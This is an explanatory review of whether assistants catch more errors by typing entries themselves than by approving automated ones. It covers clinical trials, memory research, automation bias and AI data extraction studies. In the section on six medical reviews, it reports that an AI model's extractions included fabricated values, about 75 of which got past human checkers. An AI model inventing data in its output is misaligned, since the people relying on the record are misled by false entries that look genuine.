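# Manual Data Entry, Automated Entry and Error Detection: The Evidence and What It Means for AI-Assisted Administration

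## What counts as an anomaly and as catching one

Data entry means copying information from a source, such as an invoice or a booking confirmation, into a record that people will later rely on. For a long time people did this by reading and typing. An office assistant, for example, would type the supplier, date and amount of every invoice into a ledger, and the flights, hotels and meetings of every business trip into a calendar. The same assistant may now type almost nothing, because software fills in the ledger line from the invoice, displays it with an approval button, and adds the flights to the calendar automatically.

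Products that work this way are commercially available. In July 2026, Payouts.com, a finance software company, launched AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Bacudo (2026) reported in *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* that the agents match invoices to purchase orders and request human input only when a decision falls outside preset limits.

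An anomaly is anything in a record or plan that is wrong or does not fit. The claim under test is that assistants catch more anomalies when they type entries themselves than when they approve automated ones. An assistant who has typed forty invoices from one caterer knows roughly what the caterer charges and how often the bills come, and may stop at the forty-first because it looks odd, while one who has approved forty correct entries may not look at the forty-first at all. The claim is plausible but too loose to test as it stands, because a method can catch more anomalies of one kind and fewer of another, and it can catch a larger share overall and still leave the record worse.

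### Three kinds of anomaly

An entry error is a record that differs from its source. The invoice is for $1,250 and the amount in the ledger is $12,500.

A source error is a record that accurately copies a source that is wrong. For example, a supplier sends the same bill twice, the second time under a new invoice number, and the assistant enters both exactly as written. The company then pays twice, even though every figure in the ledger matches a document.

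A conflict occurs when entries that are each correct are incompatible with one another or with what the person needs. For example, the director's flight lands at 2:10 and a meeting across town starts at 2:30. Both times match their confirmations.

People who run clinical trials have worked out such distinctions in some detail, because their staff copy patients' medical records into a study database and must vouch for the copy's accuracy. The University of Arizona's *Correcting Errors in Source Documents* (2026) lists a wrong value in a paper source document and a mismatch between source and database as separate reasons for a correction. *Measuring Data Quality* (2024), from the Society for Clinical Data Management, a professional body, defines a data error more broadly as any data point that "inaccurately represents a true value". This covers both the mistyped amount and a wrong figure on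 the original document, but not the flight and meeting times, since both are true.

Every check compares one thing with another, and it can reveal only errors that show up in that comparison. Comparing the ledger with the invoice reveals the extra zero but not the duplicate bill. Comparing the invoice with last month's invoices may reveal the duplicate, but not a mistyped date that looks reasonable. Reading through the calendar reveals the impossible meeting, but misses a flight entered on the wrong day if that day is free. In independent verification, someone makes the entry again without seeing the first version and then compares the two. Even this can't catch errors in the source, because two careful people will copy the same duplicate invoice correctly.

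In the clinical trials literature, checking a record against its source is called source data verification. In *Source Data Verification (SDV) Quality in Clinical Research*, Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) distinguish an error, which is a departure from the truth, from a discrepancy, which is a difference between two values when either or both may be wrong. Verification finds discrepancies. Trial staff could truthfully report that they had checked all the data against the source, and people then tended to conclude that the data were correct, an inference that Hamidi and colleagues call flawed.

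For *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (2014), Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues gathered 1,376 major or critical findings from drug companies' internal audits and asked the companies what each deficiency related to. Source data verification, which compares the recorded trial data with the source documents, accounted for 11.4% of them. Review of the source documents themselves, for adequacy and for compliance with the trial's protocol, accounted for 39.2%. Most of the article's authors worked for drug companies, which were paying for verification, and the article argued for doing less of it. Trials had also traditionally verified most of their data, so the auditors may have found few copying mistakes partly because earlier checks had removed them. Still, comparing the copy with the source could not have caught a large share of the serious problems.

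### What it takes to catch one

Noticing sounds like a single event, but it has several steps, and people can fail at any of them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people short programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. In some of the tasks the researchers had arranged for the agent's code to contain a defect that the supplied checks did not pick up. They then traced what happened in 71 such tasks:

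- In 65, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory check.
- In 35, that checking produced evidence that could have revealed the defect.
- In 30, the participant understood what the evidence meant.
- In 26, the participant went on to fix the defect. Participants fixed two more by reading and editing the code directly, for a total of 28.

The success rate is 92% if catching an anomaly means looking further, 49% if it means finding the evidence, and 39% if it means correcting the problem. In one task, which was close to bookkeeping, the code had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the planted defect was that it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Checking was of no use until the person thought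 of refunds as something that could go wrong.

Participants judged their own performance poorly. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five on 34 of the 43 defects they failed to resolve. Results also varied widely by defect, with participants resolving one 8% of the time and another 75% of the time. A detection rate therefore depends on the errors as much as on the people looking for them. The sequence of steps probably carries over from code to invoices, but the detection rates do not.

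To count as caught, an error must be found before some deadline. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) reports that two employees missed the error and a third found it 90 minutes after the bank had posted the entry. No money left the bank, so Citigroup caught the error if the deadline was the payment of money, but not if the ledger had to be correct from the start. For the assistant's calendar, the deadline is usually some time before the traveler reaches the airport.

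The Citigroup case complicates the contrast between typing and approving. Fintech News reported that the employee was entering the payments manually in a rarely used backup system and failed to delete fifteen zeros that were already in the amount field. The manual work therefore included a prefilled entry, meaning a value that software or an earlier record has put in a field before the person sees it. One anecdote cannot settle how often people entering data by hand notice an error already in a field, but it does show that manual entry does not guarantee they will.

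### Detection rate and residual error

The detection rate is the share of the anomalies present that a person notices. Residual error is what remains in the record after all entry and checking is done. The claim about the assistant concerns the detection rate, whereas an employer mostly cares about residual error, and a simple relation connects them:

errors left = errors present × (1 − detection rate) + errors the checker adds

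As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 entries to make in a month. An assistant who types them makes 40 errors, later notices 70% of those, and introduces errors into two correct entries while making corrections. If software makes the entries instead, it makes 10 errors, and an assistant who reviews its work notices only 30% of them and introduces no new ones.

Entry by hand leaves 40 × (1 − 0.70) + 2 = 14 anomalies, and entry by software with review leaves 10 × (1 − 0.30) + 0 = 7.

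The typist catches more than twice the share of errors that the reviewer does, but leaves twice as many uncorrected. To leave as few as the reviewer, the typist would have to catch 87.5% of their own errors. If the software made 30 errors instead of 10, however, the reviewer would leave 21, more than the typist. We therefore can't tell which method leaves fewer errors by comparing attention alone, because the result also depends on how many errors each method produces.

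False alarms are easy to forget when measuring error detection. *Incentives, Base Rate Expectations, and False Alarms* (Klein, 2001) describes two experiments in which people calculated pension benefits from data with planted errors. Klein measured both the hit rate, or detection rate, and the false alarm rate, the share of correct values that people wrongly flagged. In one experiment, some participants first worked through a dataset in which only 4% of the values were wrong, and some could win $100 in a contest that gave most weight to finding errors. Participants who had both the 4% dataset and the chance to win the prize averaged more than seven false alarms each, while the average in each of the other eight conditions was below one.

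A false alarm damages the record only if somebody changes a correct entry because of it. An assistant who phones the supplier to check before changing the amount loses only the time the call takes. The risk is particularly relevant to automated entry, because good software recreates the conditions of Klein's worst group once a manager starts rewarding people for finding mistakes in its output.

The relation is more useful when applied to one kind of anomaly at a time. Changing who does the typing changes the number of entry errors but not the number of duplicate bills the supplier sends, so the number of source errors left in the ledger depends almost entirely on the detection rate. If the month above also included eight duplicates, and the typist noticed six of them and the reviewer one, the typist would finish with 16 anomalies in the ledger and the reviewer with 14. Software's lead would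 shrink from seven anomalies to two. If each duplicate costs the firm more than a mistyped date does, the typist may be the better choice. A plain count obscures this difference in cost because a misspelled hotel and a payment of $81 trillion each count as one error.

Outside the laboratory, the detection rate is hard to measure because nobody knows how many errors there were to begin with. Sheetz and colleagues used records from 1,168 completed trials and found that source data verification led to corrections in a median of 1.1% of the data. Those corrections could cover nearly all of the copying errors or half of them. Hamidi and colleagues reviewed 28 articles on the quality of such verification and found no absolute measure of its accuracy. In the more informative studies, researchers therefore plant errors and count how many of them people find.

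### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency is checking an automated system less closely than its failures warrant, usually because it has been reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring the tendency, defines it as monitoring an automated system less often than some proper standard requires and performing worse as a result. The right standard depends on how often the system fails. An assistant who spot-checks one invoice in fifty is complacent if the software often fails but sensible if it almost never does.

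Automation bias is relying on an automated suggestion instead of looking for information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring algorithms, quotes the standard definition, which covers two kinds of error. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors when they follow a wrong suggestion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both patterns in older automation such as aviation systems, and cites evidence of automation bias with AI in tasks that include medical diagnosis.

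In the office, complacency is approving a ledger line without opening the invoice. An omission error is opening the invoice but concluding that the bill is not a duplicate because the software gave no warning. A commission error is deleting a genuine second bill because the software marked it as a copy. Omission and commission errors are both forms of automation bias, which overlaps with complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias to explain them with a single model. A missed error alone is not evidence of either, since the person may have looked carefully and still not seen it.

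### Three working arrangements and three positions

In manual entry, a person reads the source and types the record. In automated entry with human review, software creates the record and a person approves or corrects it. In automated entry without review, the software's record stays unchanged unless someone happens to notice a problem later.

An office can move between the last two by changing a setting. Microsoft sells software that turns images of invoices into ledger entries, and its *Invoice capture FAQ* gives three options for when a person must step in: always, when there are errors or warnings, or only when there are errors. Under either of the narrower options, the assistant never has to look at an invoice on which the software found nothing wrong, so even an alert assistant has a detection rate of zero for those invoices. An invoice that passes validation can go straight into the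 accounts, which Microsoft calls touchless processing. The software also stores the supplier, item and other details of a reviewed invoice and reuses them for the next similar one, so a wrong supplier account that the assistant misses once could well recur.

For travel, automated entry without review is already the default in much of the world. Google adds flights, hotels and restaurant bookings to a user's calendar from confirmation emails. According to Google's *Manage your events from Gmail*, the feature is on by default unless the user is in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The page also explains how to report an event with the wrong date or time, but the traveler has to notice the error first.

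There are three competing views on how to arrange this work. Advocates of manual entry argue that typing a record helps people know and remember it, and so notice what is wrong with it. Advocates of automation argue that people introduce so many errors when typing that software leaves a better record, even when its reviewers notice fewer problems. Advocates of double entry argue that comparing two independently entered versions catches mistakes more reliably than familiarity with the material does.

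## The case for entering data by hand

An early version of the argument for manual entry comes from air traffic control. Controllers in the United States followed each high-altitude flight on a radar display and on a flight progress strip, a slip of paper with up to 31 items of data such as the aircraft type, route and assigned altitude. A printer produced the strip before the flight entered the controller's airspace, and the controller then worked on it by hand. When the altitude changed, the controller crossed out the old figure and wrote the new one underneath. Controllers also pushed a strip out of line with the others as a reminder that the flight still needed something.

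Electronic displays were due to take over much of this work in the 1990s. *Air Traffic Controllers Operate Successfully Without Flight Progress Strips in Study* (Koenig, 1996) recounts that V. D. Hopkin, a British researcher, warned in the late 1980s that automating such tasks could do harm if nobody considered how they helped controllers think. Hopkin gave the example of a controller who chose to push a strip out of line, and wrote that this "helped the controller recall why [the action] had been taken".

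In *Automation and Cognition in Air Traffic Control*, Vortac, Edwards and colleagues (1994) reported an experiment that mostly went against the view that a repetitive, burdensome task may be worth doing by hand because it builds understanding that helps with the rest of the job. They noted that controllers wrote on flight strips partly because the law required a record of each flight. It was an open question whether this writing also had a useful side effect, and an employer can ask the same about an assistant who types invoices.

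Critics of automatic charting in anesthesia had a similar worry. Before monitors could fill in the chart automatically, staff wrote the patient's blood pressure, heart rate and other vital signs on paper every few minutes during an operation. They had to look at each reading to write it down, and critics feared they would stop looking once they no longer had to.

### Four steps from typing to noticing

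Applied to the office assistant, the argument runs as follows:

1. Typing a value forces the assistant to look at it.
2. Looking at it leaves a memory.
3. Memories of many values build a sense of what is normal.
4. That sense makes a departure from normal stand out.

The chain matters mainly for source errors and conflicts, because comparing a record with its source does not reveal them. For instance, a clerk would notice a duplicate bill only by remembering the first one or looking it up.

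The first step of the argument hardly needs an experiment, because an assistant can approve a ledger line without reading it but has to look at an invoice to copy $1,250 from it. This isn't true when the assistant pastes the amount, accepts an autocomplete suggestion or leaves a value that was already in the field, as the Citigroup employee did with the fifteen zeros.

Memory researchers have studied the second step, or something close to it, for decades. The support for the third step is mostly reasoning. Vortac and colleagues argued from older memory research that a controller who decides where to put a strip sees what flights have in common, such as a destination, and what sets one apart, such as running late or flying lower than expected. Seeing what sets a flight apart is very close to spotting an anomaly, but this was a prediction, and it concerned deciding where a strip belonged, which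 takes more thought than copying what is on it.

There is even less direct evidence for the fourth step, because the memory experiments tested whether people remembered items and included no errors for them to notice. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023), a study of an accounting firm, includes testimony from one accountant, who says that matching accounts and verifying figures is not always enjoyable but makes you notice your own mistakes.

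### Memory for what people produce themselves

The generation effect is the finding that people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. Slamecka and Graf (1978) established it in five experiments in *The Generation Effect*. In the first, 24 students went through 100 pairs of words, such as "rapid" and "fast". Half the students saw both words, while the other half saw "rapid" and the letter "f" and had to come up with the synonym "fast". Everyone said both words aloud. Afterwards, the students who had come up with the second words were better at picking them out from among new words and more confident in their choices.

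The effect also appeared when students did not know a test was coming, which is the assistant's usual situation. In the last experiment, which used rhyming pairs, students recalled 68% of the words they had generated and 61% of the words they had read.

It seems that people can look at something closely enough to use it without remembering it any better. In one recognition test, students who had produced "cave" from "save" recognized "cave" better than students who had read it, but they were no better at recognizing "save", even though they had needed to read it to find the rhyme. The contrast was less clear in a recall test with the same pairs.

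*Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) combined 310 experiments from 126 articles. On average, people remembered 58% of what they had generated and 48% of what they had read. Larger studies found smaller effects, which may mean that some small studies with disappointing results were not published. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated gain from about 10 percentage points to 8.

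The average combines two kinds of experiment. In a within-subjects experiment, each person generates some items and reads others. In a between-subjects experiment, one group generates every item and another reads every item. Only the between-subjects design resembles the choice an office faces, where an assistant either types every invoice or approves every invoice. McCurdy and colleagues found a gain of about 14 points in within-subjects experiments and 7 in between-subjects experiments. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) had already warned that within-subjects experiments exaggerate the effect, partly because people who do both tasks may pay more attention to the items they generate.

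In the same analysis, the gain was at least as large when nobody had told people to learn the material. It was about 16 points in tests given more than a day later, though few comparisons used such a long delay. But it fell below 6 points with more than 50 items, and an assistant may enter hundreds of invoices in a month. Generating an item also helped people remember where it came from, but made them slightly worse at remembering visual details such as the color of the type. If that carries over to invoices, the assistant might remember the supplier better and be less likely to notice a change in the letterhead.

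By a rough calculation, the memory advantage of typing would help an assistant catch only slightly more duplicate bills. In the between-subjects experiments, people remembered about 57% of what they generated and 50% of what they read. If we generously count typing as generating, and assume that an assistant recognizes a duplicate half the time when they remember the first bill and never when they have forgotten it, the typist catches 29% of duplicates and the reader 25%. That difference is far smaller than the one in the invented month described earlier, when the typist caught six of eight duplicates and the reviewer caught one. If there are offices with gaps that wide, the main reason is probably that the reviewer never looked at the bill. The strongest part of the case for typing may therefore be the first step, which doesn't depend on memory.

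People sometimes remember physical actions better than words. Vortac and colleagues cite an experiment by Koriat, Ben-Zur and Nussbaum (1990) in which people had to remember to carry out instructions later, such as lifting one object and replacing another. Acting the instructions out beforehand helped more than repeating them in words. Vortac and colleagues used this finding to defend paper against keyboards, reasoning that moving a particular strip is a distinctive movement, while keyboard entry involves much the same movements whatever the content. On that reasoning, typing into a ledger would not give an assistant the same benefit, even though typing is also a physical action.

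### Copying is not generating

The main objection to the memory argument is that someone typing an invoice generates nothing and only copies the amount from the page. In Slamecka and Graf's first experiment, the students who saw both words also reproduced them, by saying them aloud, and they remembered less than the students who had to generate one. *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* defines the generation effect as better retention than for material that is "simply copied, or read". If copying counts as reading, the generation effect gives the typist no advantage over someone who reads the invoice attentively.

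Research on typing supports the same conclusion. Salthouse (1985) distinguished transcription typing, or copying existing material, from composition typing, or making up the text. Secretarial schools taught transcription typists not to read for meaning, because the schools assumed this would slow them down. William Cooper described this practice in a book on skilled typewriting, quoted in Futility Closet's *Words Without Language* (2019). He added that champion typists reported seldom remembering what the text had been about.

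*A Quantitative Model of Expert Transcription Typing* (John, 1993) models how an expert copies text. The typist sees a word, retrieves its spelling from memory, and starts and completes each keystroke in turn, while looking up to three words ahead. No stage of the model involves understanding the word. John tested the model against 29 findings that Salthouse had collected from the typing literature in 1986. Two of those findings were that people type random words nearly as fast as meaningful text, and that typing skill is unrelated to how well typists understand what they have typed.

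These findings show that people can copy accurately without understanding the text, but not that they usually do. Skill and comprehension would be unrelated whether every typist understood everything or none understood anything. The champions had trained for speed, whereas ordinary typists have time to think, since Salthouse's typists read at about 250 words a minute and typed at 55 to 60. An assistant copying an invoice could use that time to question why the caterer has charged twice the usual amount, but the task doesn't require it.

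The argument for typing is weaker for codes. In John's model, a person copying random letters has to work through syllables or single letters rather than whole words, so copying a booking reference requires a closer look than copying a sentence. But McCurdy and colleagues found no generation effect for meaningless strings of letters, even when people had produced the strings themselves. An assistant who types a booking reference may therefore look at every character and remember none of them.

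### Entries that take more than copying

Much of what offices call data entry requires judgment as well as transcription, because the person has to supply something that is not on the page. An invoice may show a subtotal, a tax amount, a total and a balance due, and the assistant has to decide which belongs in the ledger. Someone may also have to choose an expense category, match the bill to an order, or describe the payment so that a colleague will understand it next year.

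The table pairs some office tasks with the laboratory tasks they most resemble and shows the share of items people remembered in the experiments McCurdy and colleagues combined. The pairings are loose, but they suggest where a benefit is likely.

| Office task | Laboratory task | Remembered after reading | Remembered after generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a booking reference | Producing a meaningless string of letters | 44% | 44% |
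| Rearranging a name to fit the ledger's format | Swapping letters to form a word | 51% | 54% |
| Describing a payment in one's own words | Producing a word from a cue alone | 51% | 66% |
| Working out a total | Solving an arithmetic problem | 39% | 60% |

The three-point difference for swapping letters could be due to chance. McCurdy and colleagues also found that people remembered more when the task gave them more freedom. They remembered 64% of items after the freest tasks and 53% after the most constrained. A blank description field may therefore help memory more than a menu of six standard phrases, although it also allows more inconsistent entries.

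An experiment on filing comes closer to office work. Lansdale, Simpson and Stroud (1990), whose study Vortac and colleagues summarize, had people attach a note to each item so that they could retrieve it later. People remembered better when they composed the note themselves than when the computer supplied it. Similarly, the computer had already printed the flight data for Hopkin's controller, who added a mark that reflected a decision. Neither example supports the claim that copying data builds understanding.

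An assistant can catch errors without relying on memory by reconciling, which means checking that figures from different places agree. An assistant who works out that three nights at $180 should cost $540 will see that a bill for $720 is wrong. Choosing a category can also expose errors. To decide whether a catering bill counts as staff training or client entertainment, the assistant has to find out what the event was, and may discover that the event never took place.

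The memory benefit of such work may be narrow, however. In Slamecka and Graf's recognition test, people better remembered the words they had produced, but not the words they were given as cues. An assistant who chooses the category "client entertainment" may likewise remember the category better, but not the amount.

### What one accounting firm forgot

Most of the memory experiments tested people within minutes, but the argument about skill concerns years. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. The firm's work included managing records of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, cars and machinery. Accountants had to calculate how much value each asset lost every year. The national accounting and tax rules often gave different figures, so the accountants also had to track the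 difference.

Until 2008 this took a lot of manual work. The firm then bought specialized software that calculated the figures and produced finished tax reports. The accountants found it so reliable that they stopped examining the reports before sending them to the tax agency. When the agency asked questions, one accountant copied the answers from the software's output. The software could display explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at them. The firm also made one accountant responsible for keeping the others' knowledge up to date, and a colleague recalled often not paying attention during the training sessions.

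After seven years, managers withdrew the software to simplify the firm's computer systems, and the replacement had no equivalent function. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had been recording the differences between the accounting and tax figures, because the old software used to do it automatically. One accountant said they had not known it needed to be done. The firm had to bring in consultants from the software's maker to reconstruct the figures.

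The case supports manual entry less strongly than it first appears to. Throughout those seven years the accountants still entered the purchase price of every asset and specified how it should lose value, but entering the figures did not preserve their understanding of what happened next. They had stopped calculating, tracking differences and checking results, all of which are closer to generation than copying is.

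The evidence is limited because it comes from one firm, depends largely on people's recollections, and includes no comparison with a similar firm that had kept working by hand. Two of the accountants had joined at about the time the software arrived, so part of the apparent loss of skill is skill they never fully developed. The software had also eliminated errors that used to be frequent in the tax reports, and while it was running, the firm's records were probably better than before. Its staff were becoming less able to judge those records, but this became a serious problem only when the software was gone.

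If the software were less reliable, the loss of knowledge would cause problems sooner, because staff would need that knowledge to catch the software's mistakes while still using it. Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating and lasting impact*, uses the case to warn that AI could leave employees unable to perform essential functions when automation fails.

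The accountants recovered by studying the regulations and the old software's manual, solving example cases in workshops, attending compulsory training and writing guides for later use. One said that checking the tax figures in a spreadsheet was "painstaking" but brought "clarity to the entire FAM [fixed asset management] process". By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. The firm then tried to automate the more repetitive parts of the work again, but expected the team to keep its expertise.

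## The case for automating the entry

The accounting firm's tax reports improved while its accountants forgot how to produce them. An advocate of automation would accept that loss of skill in exchange for better reports. On this view, familiarity with the entries matters only if it reduces errors or saves time, and typing takes attention that an assistant could use to check whether the caterer's bill is reasonable. Supporters of automatic charting in anesthesia similarly hoped for fuller records and less clerical work.

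### How often people get entries wrong

In *Analysis of Data Errors in Clinical Research Databases*, Goldberg, Niemierko and Turchin (2008) used double entry to look for errors in several databases at one academic medical center. Error rates ranged from 2.3% to 26.9%. Some errors were typing slips, and others came from misinterpreting the original documents.

That distinction explains much of the spread in published error rates. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. The last column of the table is a rough calculation of what the pooled averages would mean for a ten-field record, such as a simple invoice, if errors occurred independently in each field.

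| Method | Average share of fields wrong | Range across studies | Ten-field records with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person finds the data in a medical record | 6.57% | 0.70% to 27.84% | 49% |
| A machine scans a paper form | 0.74% | 0.02% to 3.58% | 7% |
| One person types from a structured form | 0.29% | 0.04% to 6.50% | 3% |

People who had to find and interpret the data made over 20 times as many errors as people who typed from a form. Scanning, an older kind of automation, produced more errors on average than typing from a form, although the estimate for scanning was imprecise.

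Error rates also depend on what researchers count. In a tobacco survey in India, described in *Open access tools for quality-assured and efficient data entry*, an average of 0.7% of the fields in individuals' records were wrong, but 24% of those records contained at least one error. Researchers disagree about whether a date that is off by a day is an error, and whether blank fields belong in the total. Garza and colleagues note that such choices can change a rate by a factor of two or more.

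Other differences in error rates are real. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports error rates from four study sites that used the same data system. About 0.015% of values were wrong at the best site and 2.12% at the worst, more than 100 times as many. In four drug trials described in *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, clerks made more errors where more patients were infected, because they had more non-zero numbers to type. Practice also affects error rates. In a vaccine trial in the Philippines, described in *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial*, error rates took six or seven months to stabilise, and some forms continued to cause more problems than others.

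Few of the papers that Garza and colleagues pooled compared one method with another, and researchers with embarrassing error rates may not have published them. The averages are still good enough to show that the case for automation depends on the task. Entering a standard invoice from a regular supplier is similar to typing from a form. If an assistant gets 0.29% of fields wrong and software gets 1% wrong, a reviewer has to catch 71% of the software's errors to match the assistant's accuracy. Finding a traveler's hotel dates in a long email thread is more like searching a medical record. If people get 6.57% of such fields wrong, software that gets 5% wrong produces a more accurate record even without review.

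### An AI model in six medical reviews

A systematic review in medicine gathers the studies on a question, and reviewers copy details such as sample sizes and results from each article into tables, a task called data extraction. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared data that one person extracted and another verified with data that Claude, Anthropic's language model, extracted and a person verified. It covered six reviews that were already under way and used three successive versions of Claude.

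The comparison covered 9,341 data elements from 63 studies. Gartlehner (2025), in slides titled *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, gives a breakdown of the errors and the times:

| | Claude, then a human check | A person, then a human check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
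| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

A major error was one that could lead to a wrong conclusion if uncorrected. The difference in major errors is small enough to be due to chance. The two-point difference in accuracy looks less likely to be due to chance, but the published margins of error are about what one would get by treating all 9,341 elements as independent. Those elements came from only 63 studies, and one confusing article can cause many errors, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

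The saving of 41 minutes per study is the stronger result, although the teams found it hard to track their time consistently. In the review of nerve blocks for pain after chest surgery, however, the AI-assisted method took 85 minutes per study, compared with 60 for the human-only method. Where the method saves time, an employer could use some of it for further checking, so a comparison that gave both methods equal time might favor automation by more than two points.

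Fabricated data were the only listed type of error that was more common with AI. The rate was 0.8%, which means about 75 invented values got past the person verifying them. Missed items were more common with the human-only method, but they may do less harm in an office, because a blank in the ledger is easier to notice and correct than an invented amount, which looks like any other entry.

### What the reference standard leaves out

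To calculate accuracy, the researchers needed a set of correct answers, and they started from the human-extracted data. Adjudicators compared the human and AI-assisted versions without knowing which was which. Where the versions differed, the adjudicators checked the journal article and corrected the human data if they were wrong. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, calls the result "enhanced human data extraction".

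The two methods agreed on 77.2% of the elements, and the adjudicators did not check those against the articles, so if both teams made the same mistake, it counted as correct. True accuracy could therefore be lower than 91% and 89%, by an amount that can't be determined from the study. The methods differed on 22.8% of elements, but their error rates add up to only 20.0%, so on at least 2.8% of elements they differed without either being wrong. In an earlier version of the slides, Gartlehner (2024) gives the example of one team extracting results for everyone assigned to a treatment while the other extracted results for those who followed the protocol.

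The reference standard also excludes errors in the source, such as a misprinted average in an article. The study therefore did not test whether familiarity helps people catch these errors, where advocates of manual entry expect it to help most.

The study also doesn't show how well the reviewers caught Claude's mistakes. The 9.0% of elements that were wrong are the errors left after the human check. Claude could have got 12% wrong and the reviewers caught a quarter of those, or it could have got 30% wrong and they caught 70%, since both would leave 9%.

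In an earlier test on easy material, Gartlehner gave Claude ten well-written articles on drug trials and asked for 16 items from each. Without human checking, Claude got 96.3% right. It also turned up 21 minor errors in the human data used to grade it, such as a standard deviation of 1.1 that should have been 11.1. When the researchers ran the same prompts four weeks later, the error rate was similar, but only one error was in the same place. Knowing where Claude went wrong the first time would therefore have helped a reviewer little. Such knowledge is more useful when mistakes recur, as they may with a supplier.

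The comparison has two limitations for an office. Both methods ended with a check by someone who had not made the first version, so neither resembles an assistant who types an invoice and notices a problem along the way. Each team also had different people, who were not randomly assigned. Error rates varied far more between reviews than between methods. In preliminary results from two reviews, the human-only error rates were 6.5% and 15.4%, while the AI-assisted rates were 5.5% and 13.6%. A slightly more careful person on either team could account for the gap of one or two points between methods.

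### Trials with newer models

A randomized trial could settle some of this. *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to randomly assign people either to verify an AI model's extractions or to do human double extraction, in which two people extract the same data. This is a tougher comparison than the one used for Claude, because Cochrane, which sets standards for medical reviews, requires two independent extractions for outcome data. Participants would record group sizes and event counts from ten sleep medicine trials, chosen from a database of known extraction errors. The researchers planned to publish in 2026, but the results do not seem to have appeared by early December.

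A second plan, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), largely repeats the 2025 design with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 trials of treatments for children. Again, nobody will check the items on which the two teams agree, so any errors they share will be missed. But the researchers also intend to compare Claude's original output, before any human verification, with the reference standard. That should make it possible to calculate what share of the known errors the verifier caught.

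Smaller studies mostly support using AI with a human check. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers extracted data with and without an AI model's suggestions. With the suggestions, their accuracy was 85% rather than 80%, and they took 27% less time per task. They said that the output needed checking but helped them find the right place in the article. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), clinical trial staff also extracted information faster and more accurately with AI than without it.

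Results for AI extraction are mixed. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a 2026 case study in health economics, found a mean accuracy of 73%, and about a quarter of the extracted cost figures were wrong. Some tests of newer models can't compare software with people. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, for example, tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight orthopedic studies against data that two medical students extracted and a surgical resident verified, so the human data counted as correct by definition.

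A comparison of accuracy before and after review is more useful for an employer. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents extract clinical trial data and a person reviews only the cells where they disagree. Reviewing 15.6% of the cells raised accuracy from 91.70% to 95.22%, removing about 42% of the errors. Most of the remaining errors were presumably in cells where the agents agreed, which nobody reviewed.

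### Bookkeeping with AI

Entering an invoice takes more judgment than entering a sample size, because someone has to decide which account it belongs in. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on 160 tasks set in invented companies. Mercor, an AI data company, built the test with Ramp, which sells finance software. Accountants wrote the tasks and a checklist for grading each answer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the checklist criteria overall and 58.6% on data entry. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully correct on all eight attempts.

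The researchers had selected material on which earlier models scored poorly, so these aren't error rates for ordinary invoices. The kinds of failure are more informative. The leading models usually found the right documents and then reasoned badly about them. In a practice task, Muse Spark 1.1 confirmed that an account had a zero balance in both the ledger and a supporting record, and concluded that no adjustment was needed. Both records were incorrect because someone had put $23,500 of lawyers' fees in the wrong account.

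If software makes mistakes of that kind, the result depends on the accountant who reviews its work. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied such reviewers in *Human + AI in Accounting*. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that they surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed records of more than 200,000 transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms that used AI accounting software.

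An economist's blog post, *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), quotes the main results from the working paper. Accountants who used AI extensively spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week. They spent more time on client communication and quality assurance, which supports the argument that typing displaces more valuable work. AI users also served 55% more clients per week and finished the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner.

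The firms' ledgers also became more detailed, with 12% more accounts in use. Murray explains that the software might divide a broad category such as payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals. Choi and Xie treat this as an improvement in quality, and it probably is for someone trying to understand a company's spending. But the added detail doesn't show that the entries are accurate, because software that spread payments across the wrong accounts would also increase the number in use.

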